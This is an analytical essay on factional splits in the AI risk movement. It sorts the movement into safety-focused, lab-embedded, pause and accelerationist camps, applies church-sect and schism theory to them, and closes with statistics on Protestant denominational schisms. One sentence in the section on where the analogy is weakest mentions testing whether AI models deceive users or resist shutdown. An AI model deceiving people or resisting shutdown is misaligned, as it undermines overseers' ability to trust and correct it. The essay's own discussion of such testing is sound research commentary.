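# Factional splits in the AI risk movement: what predicts them and what they cost

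## The AI risk movement and its four camps

The AI risk movement consists of the people and organisations whose work is based on the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. It has no formal membership or governing body. Its adherents broadly agree on the danger but disagree about what to do. Some research safety outside the AI companies, some research it inside them, and some campaign to make the companies stop. A rival camp, the accelerationists, opposes all three groups. Accelerationists want AI built faster and regard most of the warnings as fantasy. A camp here means a loose grouping that shares a strategy, whether or not it has an organisation.

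Sociologists have studied division in churches and protest movements for about a century, but there appears to be no large study of splits in the AI risk movement. Any account of why the movement divides and how the divisions harm it therefore has to rely on evidence from other movements and check it against a few cases from this one.

### From a mailing list to the frontier labs

The AI risk movement grew out of a group that favored rapid technological progress over caution. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it back to around 1995 and the Extropians, an internet mailing list of transhumanists who hoped technology would remove the biological limits on human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became a prominent voice on the list. Around 1998 he declared that the foundation of his ethics was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible". The singularity is the point at which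 machine intelligence rapidly outgrows ours. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, were also on the list.

Yudkowsky then changed his mind. In 2001 he set out a technical agenda for "Friendly AI", but he never found a solution that satisfied him. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the problem. His blog writing grew into LessWrong, a forum on rationality. Its members were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as a human, well before the subject was respectable.

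The same circle helped start the industry it now fears. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who, according to Justen, invested within weeks. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, instead credits the investment to Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and says Thiel thought the bet was crazy. In 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, partly so that DeepMind would not control AGI alone.

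Larger sums came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to work out how to do the most good. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published a harsh critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and the funder did not make advanced AI an official area for grants until 2016. Justen, who discloses working for an employer funded by Coefficient Giving, puts its spending in this area since then at more than $530 million. MIRI, the institute Karnofsky had criticized, received about $14.8 million in five grants between 2016 and 2020, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post guide.

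### Two statements in 2023

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the movement to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024) signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. Yudkowsky thought the letter far too weak. In *Time*, he called for a worldwide shutdown, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

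Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the lab leaders signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, also signed.

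The letter specified an action, its minimum duration and the companies that would have to take it. The statement named only a danger, so a chief executive could sign it and keep training models. The statement's long list of signatories in May 2023 is therefore good evidence of agreement about the risk but almost none of agreement about the remedy, which is where the camps differ.

### The safety-focused camp

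The safety-focused camp consists of researchers, funders and policy groups outside the AI companies who do not make a halt their main demand. Coefficient Giving and the Center for AI Safety are typical members. The camp wants technical research on controlling AI, tests of powerful models, disclosure of the results and, in many cases, strict controls on exports of advanced chips. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls its usual method the "inside game", in which experts take posts in government and think tanks and argue for caution from there. The method has produced results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules, Britain set up an AI Security Institute that tests models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing requirements that safety advocates had championed. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken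 and delay its act.

The camp argues, roughly, that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and nobody has a method for ensuring that a very capable system's goals are compatible with human ones. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that humans' inability to control AI ends humanity was 10 percent. In the camp's view, a risk of that size justifies a great deal of research and regulation but does not show that development must stop. The camp also holds that because such regulation is technical, the people who write it need expert advice more than a mass movement. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht has argued that such a movement would muddy the policy debate with "untractable or misguided proposals".

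The 10 percent figure should not carry much weight. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had taken money from four organisations tied to effective altruism, and critics object to putting probabilities on such scenarios at all. But the argument holds even if the figure is much lower.

### The lab-embedded camp

People in the lab-embedded camp pursue safety from inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Amodei is their best-known spokesman, and their main organization is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Hassabis is harder to classify. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) puts Google nearer the accelerationist end of the industry, but in July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release.

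The camp made its clearest collective demand that month. In a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies urged the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, but they did not yet ask anyone to use them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 people signed and that Anthropic itself joined them. A few days later the count was above 1,200.

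People in this camp fear advanced AI but support building it because they believe the dangerous systems will exist anyway. If Anthropic stopped, they argue, OpenAI, Google and xAI would continue. They also argue that only a company with the most advanced models can study how those models fail, set standards that competitors feel pressure to copy, and warn governments early when something goes wrong. In their view, tests on the fifth-best model would not reveal much about the best one.

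A company can use this argument to excuse almost any concession it needs to make to stay ahead. Vox reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to understand and control them, citing competitive pressure and the lack of regulation. Researchers also described mixed motives to Sun, saying that they hoped to make the technology safer and that they wanted a financial stake before AI devalued everyone's labour.

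This camp is closely tied to the safety-focused one. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, and joined the company himself in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz was an early investor. People around Yudkowsky consider the company hypocritical.

### The pause advocates

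Pause advocates campaign to halt or ban the development of the most powerful AI, temporarily or until someone shows it is safe. PauseAI and its American counterpart, PauseAI US, lobby and hold lawful protests. Stop AI is more confrontational. Yudkowsky supplies much of the theory. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a related demand in a statement against building superintelligence.

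They start from the same technical worry but draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that if nobody can control a sufficiently powerful system, it makes little difference who builds it first, and a careful company only adds another competitor. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, compares the labs to Exxon, which knew about the effects of fossil fuels and lied. He told Transformer that some safety people still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although all the companies are in one "race to the bottom".

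De Simone also says that a pause on AGI is broadly popular with Americans. Polls on regulation offer some support for that but don't settle it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, but that doesn't mean they want a halt. Turnout at protests has been modest. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi found a one-day PauseAI protest so easy to ignore that he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week.

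### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and see most safety restrictions as harmful. Prominent examples include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In the United States, they mainly call for a light national standard that overrides state AI laws.

The accelerationists' best argument is that delay harms people. Tens of millions of people have cancer now, many millions have Alzheimer's disease, and 700 million live in poverty. If advanced AI could relieve much of this, every year of precaution harms real people too. Accelerationists add that safety rules protect incumbents, because start-ups, unlike large labs, cannot pay for compliance teams. Vox remarks that accelerationists rarely acknowledge how well their principles match their financial interests. That is fair, but it does not answer the argument about delay.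 The argument is weaker the more likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree about how likely it is.

The camp takes its name from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that emerged on Twitter in late 2022. An anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos, argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that people should help this process even if the minds that eventually spread to the stars are not biological. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" brought a milder version to a wider public. According to Justen, fewer people call themselves e/acc now than at the peak in 2024, and a broader pro-Trump "Tech Right" has absorbed the attitude.

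Accelerationists closely resemble the AI risk movement. The Yudkowsky of 1998 would have fit in with e/acc. Both sides think about the very long term. The writer in Prospect explains the doomers' side through the philosopher William MacAskill, for whom even a small chance that AI destroys the countless people still to come deserves as much attention as climate change. Sun finds that effective altruists and e/accs both firmly believe in technological progress. But accelerationists are rivals of the AI risk movement, because they do not accept its defining premise and are trying to defeat it rather than steer it. The distinction is less clear inside a single company, where the two outlooks can compete for control. NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* described worry about controlling AI as a prominent tension in the fight over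 Altman's job at OpenAI in late 2023.

### Why AI ethics usually stands apart

Most observers count AI ethics researchers separately from the AI risk movement, although they also criticise the AI companies. Timnit Gebru, who researched bias at Google until the company dismissed her in 2020, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased facial recognition. Many in this field objected to the pause letter. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that it "distracts from the real issues".

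Bristow and colleagues trace the division mainly to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. Their judgements about urgency, money and even each other's good faith follow from this disagreement. The two groups also differ in values. Safety researchers lean towards the greatest good of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

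Bristow and colleagues still regard the two-camp picture as a caricature, since both sides distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same policies. This is a good reason not to treat the two as enemies, but it does not make ethics researchers part of the AI risk movement, because their work does not start from the expectation of catastrophe.

### Faction, split and coordination cost

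A faction is an organised group that contests the direction of the larger body it belongs to. One example is the circle around Dario and Daniela Amodei at OpenAI in 2020, who thought Altman was putting speed ahead of safety, although it is hard to tell from outside how organised they were before they left.

A split, or schism, occurs when a faction leaves to form or join a rival organisation that claims the same cause, as the group that founded Anthropic did. One person's resignation is not a split, however much attention it gets. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The news spread so widely that *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) set out to explain why, but no faction left with him. Camps can also disagree without splitting. PauseAI and Coefficient Giving want different things, but neither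 broke away from the other.

Coordination cost is what a movement loses in time, money, credibility or agreed action because its parts must bargain with, contradict or fight one another. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, then had to issue a statement condemning violence. The statement took little effort, but Leicht raises a larger worry, that the public will associate sober policy groups with "perceived crackpot protesters".

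### How journalists redrew the map

Journalists and commentators have been sorting these people into categories since the pause letter, and the categories have changed. ITPro Today and Semafor published classifications in 2023, as did Schneier in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. The 2026 classifications include the Vox article and Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, which charts the policy proposals that technology executives published that July.

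| Map | Sorts people by | Groups or positions |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March 2023 | The harm they fear | Killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy, national security |
| ITPro Today, April 2023 | What they believe about AGI | AI safety, AGI believers, AI doomers, AI ethicists |
| Schneier, September 2023 | Language and motives | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors |
| Vox, March 2026 | How fast AI should advance | A line from accelerationists to doomers, with companies placed along it |
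| Axios, August 2026 | Whether to spread powerful AI or contain it | Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang for spreading; Amodei and the pacing petitioners for containing; Altman in between |

In 2023 the maps grouped people mostly by what they believed or feared. By 2026 they grouped people by what they wanted the government to do, and the names on them were increasingly companies. "AGI believers" is no longer a separate group, presumably because belief in AGI no longer distinguishes anyone in the industry. Present harms such as bias appeared on all three earlier maps but are missing from both later ones.

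Five articles are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the two from 2026 are about the industry, where one would expect few ethicists. Justen's wider guide still includes the ethicists, as part of a left-leaning coalition opposed to AI in its current form, and adds the populist right around Steve Bannon. Qureshi (2026), introducing the interview with Sun, describes "AI populists" who see the technology as one more way for corporate elites to concentrate power, and who have mostly fought data centres.

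The meaning of "doomer" has broadened the most. The Washington Post's 2023 guide used it for people who had concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out human life, a narrower group than the AI safety community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, super PACs (political spending groups) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were using it for that whole community. Sun calls it the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and an extremely effective insult in Washington. She says it is less of an insult at the frontier labs because many people who work there are doomers.

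## What church-sect theory and schism theory predict

Journalists have sorted the AI camps by what they fear, what they believe and what they want from governments, and each method produced different groupings. Sociologists of religion had a similar problem for decades. *Field Studies and Religious Movements* recounts how they sorted religious groups by size, members' income, doctrine and origin, and ended up with conflicting definitions. From the 1960s, many adopted a single scale instead, and several of the best-known theories of why religious groups divide now use it.

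Almost all of this theory comes from research on churches, so its claims about the AI risk movement are only predictions, and some may well fail.

### Church and sect

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished churches from sects by how people became members. People are normally born into a church, while an adult asks to join a sect, which decides whether to accept them. Weber did not expect any real group to match either description exactly. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society compares the two concepts to the inch, a unit for comparing one thing with another.

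Weber's colleague Ernst Troeltsch, a theologian, developed the church-sect distinction using Christian history. In his account, a church accepts the social order, tries to include everyone and usually seeks an understanding with the state, while a sect is small and strict and avoids or opposes the state. *Sects and Cults*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that sects always arise in opposition, either to churches that have come to accept the wider society or to some other part of their surroundings.

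The American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr turned the two types into a sequence in *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929). People to whom the established churches have little to offer, usually the poor, form a sect. The sect demands hard work and plain living, so its members tend to get richer. Their children grow up in the group without having chosen it. Within a generation or two, the sect has comfortable members, trained clergy and a good local reputation, and it has become a denomination. The poor no longer feel at home there, so some leave and start a new sect. Niebuhr blamed the churches for this more than the people who left. First Things' *Social Sources of Denominationalism*, a later commentary, quotes a passage saying that the evil lies in the conditions that make "the rise of sects desirable and necessary".

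Sects often soften over time, but not every history fits that pattern. The sociologist David Martin objected in 1962 that many denominations, including the Methodists, were never sects. Even the Quakers, who fit better, grew rich but kept many of their sectarian habits, according to the summary in First Things' *Denominations and Sects*. The sociologists J. Milton Yinger and Bryan Wilson wrote of "established sects", which last for generations without becoming respectable.

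By this time the two types had collected so many traits that many real groups fell between them. A group might be strict about doctrine but friendly to the state, or small but undemanding. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson proposed keeping only one trait, which was whether a group accepts its social environment, as a church does, or rejects it, as a sect does. Since groups can accept or reject their surroundings to different degrees, the two words mark the ends of a scale. In *Church and Sect Revisited* (1971), Johnson reported that sociologists still disagreed about the definition, although most agreed that a group's attitude to its surroundings was important.

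### Tension, and the direction of a split

Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who built much of the later theory, call the quantity on Johnson's scale tension. *Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* (2018) quotes their 1985 definition, the degree to which a group is "in a state of tension with its surrounding sociocultural environment", which is close to circular. Bainbridge and Stark (1980) had already asked in *Sectarian Tension* whether the concept was too vague, and had divided it into difference, antagonism and separation, which researchers can measure separately. Members of a high-tension group live by unusual standards, they and outsiders disapprove of each other, and they find most of their friends and spouses inside the group.

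Stark and Bainbridge (1979), in *Of Churches, Sects, and Cults*, call a breakaway that raises tension with the surrounding society a sect movement and one that lowers it a church movement. Both can start in the same congregation. Some members do well in the outside world, so they lose friends and income by following rules against drinking or working on the Sabbath. Others have little to lose outside and get most of what they value from the group. The successful members usually end up running the group, so it gradually becomes more respectable, and the people who joined for the strictness eventually leave and start again. This is Niebuhr's cycle with a motive for each side. If the strict members keep control instead, the successful ones may leave and found something milder.

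One secular split produced a milder group. Soon after its founding, the National Organization for Women (NOW), the American feminist group, decided to support abortion rights, and a faction from Ohio left. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) reports that this faction formed the Women's Equity Action League, a haven for women uncomfortable with polarising issues such as abortion. NOW also lost many members with ties to labour unions because it supported the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have invalidated the special protections for working women that unions had long championed. Tension explains this loss less well, because these women belonged to two organisations with incompatible aims and chose their unions.

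*A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* (2017), however, starts from the common observation that splinter groups are often more violent and more extreme than the groups they left. Part of this reputation may come from news coverage, since violent splinter groups get more of it than moderate ones.

Some groups don't come from a split. Stark and Bainbridge call a group with new beliefs and no parent body a cult. In that technical sense, the Extropians of the 1990s and the first e/acc accounts on Twitter were closer to cults than to sects, because neither had broken away from anything. Theories of schism explain little about how such groups begin.

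### What strictness buys

Strict, high-tension churches often get more from their members than lenient ones do. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained this with free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides without contributing much to it, and *Religious extremism*, which he wrote with Berman, sets out the argument. A congregation's value to each member depends on the enthusiasm and help of the others, but a church cannot easily tell who is contributing little. It can, however, place visible burdens on everyone, such as odd clothes, food rules or bans on modern medicine. These seemingly pointless demands drive off half-hearted people and make life outside the group harder, so the members who stay put more into life inside it. A church social can become "the highlight of the week" for members whose church bans dances, films, gambling and drink.

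A rule that only burdens members can still leave some of them better off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group has twenty members, ten who give it ten hours a week and ten who give it two, and each member's benefit equals the average, six. The group then adopts a strange dress code. The burden is equivalent to three hours for a committed member and ten for a half-hearted one, who has better prospects outside the group and more to lose there. The half-hearted members leave, and the average rises to ten. Each committed member's benefit, after subtracting the burden of three, is now seven instead of six. A half-hearted person who rejoined would get a benefit of about nine but bear a burden of ten.

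The same logic connects strictness to tension, because a rule that sets members apart from their neighbours also burdens them. McBride (2005) builds a game-theoretic model of religious competition in which low-tension denominations require little of their adherents and high-tension ones have strict requirements.

Strict groups suit people with few good alternatives. Someone with a degree, a high salary and an agreeable job gives up more by joining one, so Iannaccone and Berman expect such people to prefer less demanding groups. This could matter a good deal in the AI risk movement, where many people could work for an AI company.

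Outside money makes a group attractive to people who don't share its aims, so the group has to demand more sacrifice to keep them out. Berman found what looks like this effect among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. Over three decades of increasingly generous support from the Israeli government and from Jews abroad, men extended their religious studies by about ten years and women had two more children on average, while other Israeli Jews had fewer. Another possible explanation is that the subsidies made long study and large families affordable. Still, the argument is directly relevant to the AI risk movement, much of which depends on donations from a few very rich people.

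Division can be harmless on this view. Iannaccone and Berman agree with Adam Smith, who thought religious zeal was dangerous in a society with one sect or "two or three great sects", but harmless in one with several hundred. With that many rivals, a small sect must learn some moderation. The AI risk movement has three main camps, which is within the range Smith thought dangerous.

### Why members leave together

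Tension theory deals with the direction of a breakaway and what keeps members committed, but it is less helpful on timing. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining schism in American protestant denominations, 1890-1990*, point out that every denomination has internal disagreements, so disagreement cannot explain why only some split. They look for the trigger in consolidation, by which they mean mergers and the founding of new national bodies, tighter central control, and attempts to make local congregations follow a common policy. All of these take decisions away from people who used to make them.

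The American Methodists, for example, disagreed about slavery from the founding of their church in 1784. In 1816 they agreed that a slaveholder could not hold church office in a state where the law allowed him to free his slaves. This compromise lasted nearly thirty years. Then a southern bishop acquired slaves through inheritance and marriage. Georgia law forbade him to free them, so he had not broken the rule, but in 1844 the church's General Conference tried to remove him anyway. Two years later the southerners formed a separate church. Slavery had divided the Methodists for sixty years, but the attempt to enforce one side's policy finally split the church. Sutton and Chaves found statistical support for the argument in the case of mergers and foundings, and they suspect that it also holds for political parties, unions and social movements.

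Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, who studied social movements, predicted in a 1966 essay that exclusive organisations would have more splits than inclusive ones. Inclusive organisations ask for little more than a signature or a subscription, while exclusive ones put recruits through a long trial period and expect them to accept discipline. When leaders change the doctrine, a member who has given up friends and perhaps a career for it will find the change much harder to ignore than a subscriber would. This prediction seems to conflict with the claim that strictness holds a group together, but both could be true if strict groups lose few individuals and, when they do lose people, lose them in blocs.

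The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for an unhappy member's choice between leaving (exit) and complaining or organising for change from inside (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. Loyalty delays their exit and gives them time to seek change from inside.

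Hirschman also discussed the special case of people who cannot fully exit, which closely fits AI. Unlike a customer who stops buying a firm's products, an official who resigns over a reckless war still has to live in the country that is fighting it. The official therefore has a reason to stay and try to prevent something worse. Hirschman, with the Vietnam War in mind, warned that officials can use this reason to justify staying far too long. The lab-embedded camp makes the same argument for working at a frontier lab, and it can be abused in the same way.

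Social psychologists began studying splits late. Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, complained that traditional theories of group development mostly ignore splits. Bruce Tuckman's model, for example, ends with the group adjourning and doesn't account for new groups forming from it. The main earlier exception was research on the Church of England, whose governing synod voted in 1992 to ordain women as priests.

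Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, analysed a video and a booklet that Forward in Faith, an organisation of the vote's opponents, produced for a rally. People who identify with the same group normally expect to agree and keep working at it. Sani and Reicher argue that they stop when some of them believe a change would turn the group into something else. Forward in Faith described women priests as such a change. It held that the change cut the Church of England off from the rest of Christianity and altered its doctrine, so that the Church's existence was at stake. This belief led to all-out opposition, but it did not determine whether opponents planned to leave. That depended on whether they expected a chance to advance their position from within, which Hirschman calls voice.

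Sani and Todman (2002), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, turned this account into a causal chain and tested it on 211 Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women. In this model, members see a new norm as a fundamental change to something central in the group and conclude that its identity has changed. This makes them want to split, partly because they feel unable to voice dissent and partly because the group no longer seems like a single body. The officials' answers fitted the model, but this support is limited because everyone in the sample already opposed the change, the study measured intentions rather than departures, and answers that fit one order of causes can often fit another.

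Leaving in a group also seems to differ from leaving alone. *When "we" leave "them"* (2019) reports two studies. The first, with 284 participants, confirmed that a schism has two components, the exit of a subgroup and the formation of a new overarching group. The second, with 261 participants, found that support for a schism and a person's own intention to quit involved distinct psychological processes. If this holds for AI companies, a wave of resignations is poor evidence that a split is coming.

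### Where the AI camps fall on the scale

Nobody has measured how much tension each AI camp has with the society around it, so ranking the camps is a matter of judgement. The ranking also depends on which society is meant. Pause advocates say that most Americans agree with them, and if they are right, they are in low tension with voters but high tension with Silicon Valley. The companies, investors and governments that control AI development seem the better reference point, because they provide the jobs, money and access that a group that opposes them goes without.

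By that yardstick, the lab-embedded camp has the lowest tension. Its beliefs are unusual, since few people in other industries think their employer's product might kill everyone. But its members work for ordinary salaries and shares, their companies sell to ordinary customers, and even their "Pacing the Frontier" petition did not call for a slowdown. The safety-focused camp has slightly more tension. It wants rules that bind the companies, and it depends on a small circle of funders and friends, which gives it some separation. But it also relies on the inside game, which means it has largely accepted the existing order.

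PauseAI belongs well above both because it wants some of the world's richest companies to stop their main work. Its lobbying and lawful protests keep it below the more confrontational Stop AI.

The scale also applies to the accelerationists, who moved along it quickly. They started with an anonymous Twitter account in 2022, and by 2026 they were associating with presidential advisers and large investors. They may now be in more tension than PauseAI with voters who want more regulation.

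The movement as a whole has also become more respectable. It went from an internet mailing list to government institutes and company boards in about thirty years, and groups that demand a halt formed only near the end of that period. This looks like Niebuhr's cycle, but ChatGPT alarmed many people at about the same time, and some of them would probably have started protest groups even if the older organisations had stayed poor and obscure.

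### Where the analogy is weakest

Sutton and Chaves argue that a religious split succeeds when a new national body wins over existing local churches, with their members and money. The AI risk movement has no congregations and few comparable local units, and those who move in a split are mostly staff, donors and investors. A dozen researchers with a rich backer can therefore complete a split that would take a dissident minister years. Splits are also harder to identify, because engineers often leave technology companies to found competitors, and only some of them claim to be serving the original cause.

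Niebuhr's cycle depends partly on children who never chose the sect, but nearly all members of the AI risk movement joined as teenagers or adults. The movement has to gain respectability through money and access instead, which may be faster. It also has no sacraments. Many opponents of women priests believed that a woman could not validly celebrate communion whatever the synod decided, so a compromise would have left them unsure whether they had received a sacrament at all. A company's decision to weaken a safety pledge may feel like a betrayal, but the company can reverse it the following year.

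Many of the camps' claims about AI can be tested, unlike religion, which Iannaccone and Berman call the ultimate "credence good" because no amount of experience in this life is enough to judge its quality. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, and the results could change minds in every camp. The central claim, that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, is harder to test. A year without a catastrophe would not settle it, because sceptics expect none and most pause advocates expect none until the systems become powerful enough. So evidence could shrink some of the disagreements between camps and leave others unchanged. Church-sect theory does not account for divisions that end because one side turned out to be right.

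The most important difference is probably that church members pay to belong, while lab employees are paid. The free-rider argument has little force inside a company, which can measure work and dismiss people who don't do it, though it may still hold for volunteer campaigns. According to Sani and Reicher, an employee who believes that the company has betrayed its purpose, and who has no say in the matter, should want to leave. But that employee may also hold shares worth several million dollars that depend on staying. Investors may offer even more to a group that leaves to start a rival, and we cannot tell from studies of Anglican clergy which incentive is stronger. NOW's union members are perhaps a closer parallel, because they too had to weigh a cause against the organisation that protected their livelihoods.

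The usual defence of terms such as "sect" is that the theory concerns how groups recruit, hold together and divide, whatever they believe. A group that is entirely right about AI can still have free riders, and NOW's splits have no bearing on whether women deserved equal rights. Sutton and Chaves treat schism as an organisational process rather than a purely doctrinal dispute, and their argument applies whether the doctrine is sound or foolish. Some people would still object to the vocabulary, because calling a camp a sect, or worse a cult, invites readers to treat its warnings as superstition. Opponents of the movement already use "doomer" for that purpose in Washington.

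The reply is correct for most of the theory, but not for the part about credence goods, which explains why people want religion by starting from the premise that nobody can verify its promises. Applying that part to AI assumes something about the evidence for AI risk, so it is better left out. The objection is also fair as a criticism of wording, since "more radical breakaway" conveys everything useful in "sect movement" without the insult.

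### Six predictions

The theories yield at least six predictions for the AI risk movement. They all predate the splits since 2021, so nobody could have fitted them to those cases, but anyone choosing among them now does so with hindsight.

1. When a group in the movement gains money and access to power, its demands will soften, and within a few years some of its disappointed members will found a more radical group. This is Niebuhr's cycle without the children. It fails if the founders of the radical groups mostly come from elsewhere, such as environmental campaigning, because they would then be newcomers to the cause and not people whom the older groups had let down.

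2. Breakaways from a group that is growing more respectable will be more radical than the group they leave, and breakaways from a group that is growing more militant will be milder. Stark and Bainbridge's account of who gains and who loses from tension implies both. An even more militant faction that leaves an increasingly militant group would count against them.

3. Splits will come soon after a founding, a merger or an attempt to impose a policy on people who used to decide for themselves, as Sutton and Chaves argue. Long-standing disagreement without such an event should not be enough. Nearly every AI organisation is young, so almost any split will come "soon after a founding", and that part of the prediction is too easy to satisfy. The harder test is whether someone tried to tighten control shortly before people left.

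4. Organisations that demand discipline and agreement on doctrine will split more often than loose ones whose members disagree just as much. This is Zald and Ash's prediction. It puts a small direct-action group at greater risk than a network of grant recipients. If loose networks and tight groups turn out to split at similar rates, the terms of membership don't matter much.

5. People will leave as a group only when they believe both that the organisation has betrayed its purpose and that they can no longer change it from inside. Where they still have a real say, they will stay and form a faction. The prediction comes from Sani and Reicher, with help from Hirschman, and a group that walked out despite having real influence would contradict it. Letters and memos from before the departure are the best evidence, because people who have already left have every reason to describe what happened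 as a betrayal.

6. The groups that ask the most of their members will stay small, get more work out of each person and attract few people who could earn a fortune at a frontier lab. If such a group receives a large grant and does not raise its demands, the average commitment of its members will fall. Iannaccone's argument would be in trouble if well-paid lab researchers joined the most demanding campaigns in large numbers, or if new money left the members' average effort unchanged.

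## What records of past splits show

The prediction about timing is the easiest of the six to check against history. The best statistics on when groups split come from Protestant denominations. Reference books list the years in which American churches began, merged and divided, so a researcher can calculate how long after each founding or merger the splits came. There appears to be no comparable record for AI organisations. The best-known study of who leaves with whom is of a university karate club.

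### A century of Protestant splits

Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow published the first statistical study of American schisms in 1988, and Sutton and Chaves later extended its data. The extended data cover 178 denominations from the Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed families, nearly every one that existed in the United States between 1890 and 1990 and had at least 1,000 members at some point. These denominations had 68 schisms, about two every three years. The count excludes ministers who left without any congregations, and it treats a split that took a dozen congregations the same as one that took thousands.

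Sutton and Chaves divided each denomination's history into one-year pieces, 9,358 in all, and noted whether the denomination split in that year. The share of denominations that ever split would be a poor measure of risk, because some lasted a century and others merged after a few years. The yearly records give a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event will happen to an organisation still exposed to it. There were 68 schisms, so the rate was about 0.7% a year, or one schism for every 138 years of a denomination's life. Denominations disappeared 51 times, nearly always through a merger, and were not counted after that.

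The average rate doesn't show when in its life a denomination is most likely to split, so Sutton and Chaves fitted models to the 8,125 denomination-years for which they had membership figures. The models treat the logarithm of the rate as a sum of terms, which means each factor multiplies the rate. A coefficient of zero leaves the rate unchanged, and a coefficient of −1 multiplies it by e^−1, or about 0.37.

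### How the risk changes with time

After a founding or a merger, the fitted rate is

r = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 ln t)

and after a schism, for both the parent and the new body, it is

r = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 ln t)

where r is the rate of schism per year, t is the number of years since the event and ln is the natural logarithm. One year after the event, ln t is zero, so only the first number in each equation matters. Since e^−6.180 is 0.0021 and e^−7.833 is 0.0004, the rate is about five times higher one year after a founding or merger than one year after a schism. The second number gives the direction. After a founding or merger the rate falls, quickly at first, and after a schism it slowly rises. The curves meet where the two exponents are equal, which requires 0.556 ln t = 1.653, and so t is about 20 years.

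| Years since the event | Yearly rate after a founding or merger | Yearly rate after a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

All these rates are far below the average of 0.7% because the two equations leave out the terms for size and for membership in a liberal federation, so they apply to a denomination of 1,000 members that belongs to no such federation. For a larger denomination, the rate is multiplied by the number of members in thousands raised to the power 0.435. With 100,000 members the multiplier is 7.4, which puts the rate one year after a founding at about 1.5%.

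The fivefold gap is also brief. For a denomination that stays at 100,000 members, the yearly rates add up to roughly a 12% chance of a schism in the twenty years after a founding or merger, compared with 7% in the twenty years after a schism. Most new denominations do not split in their first twenty years.

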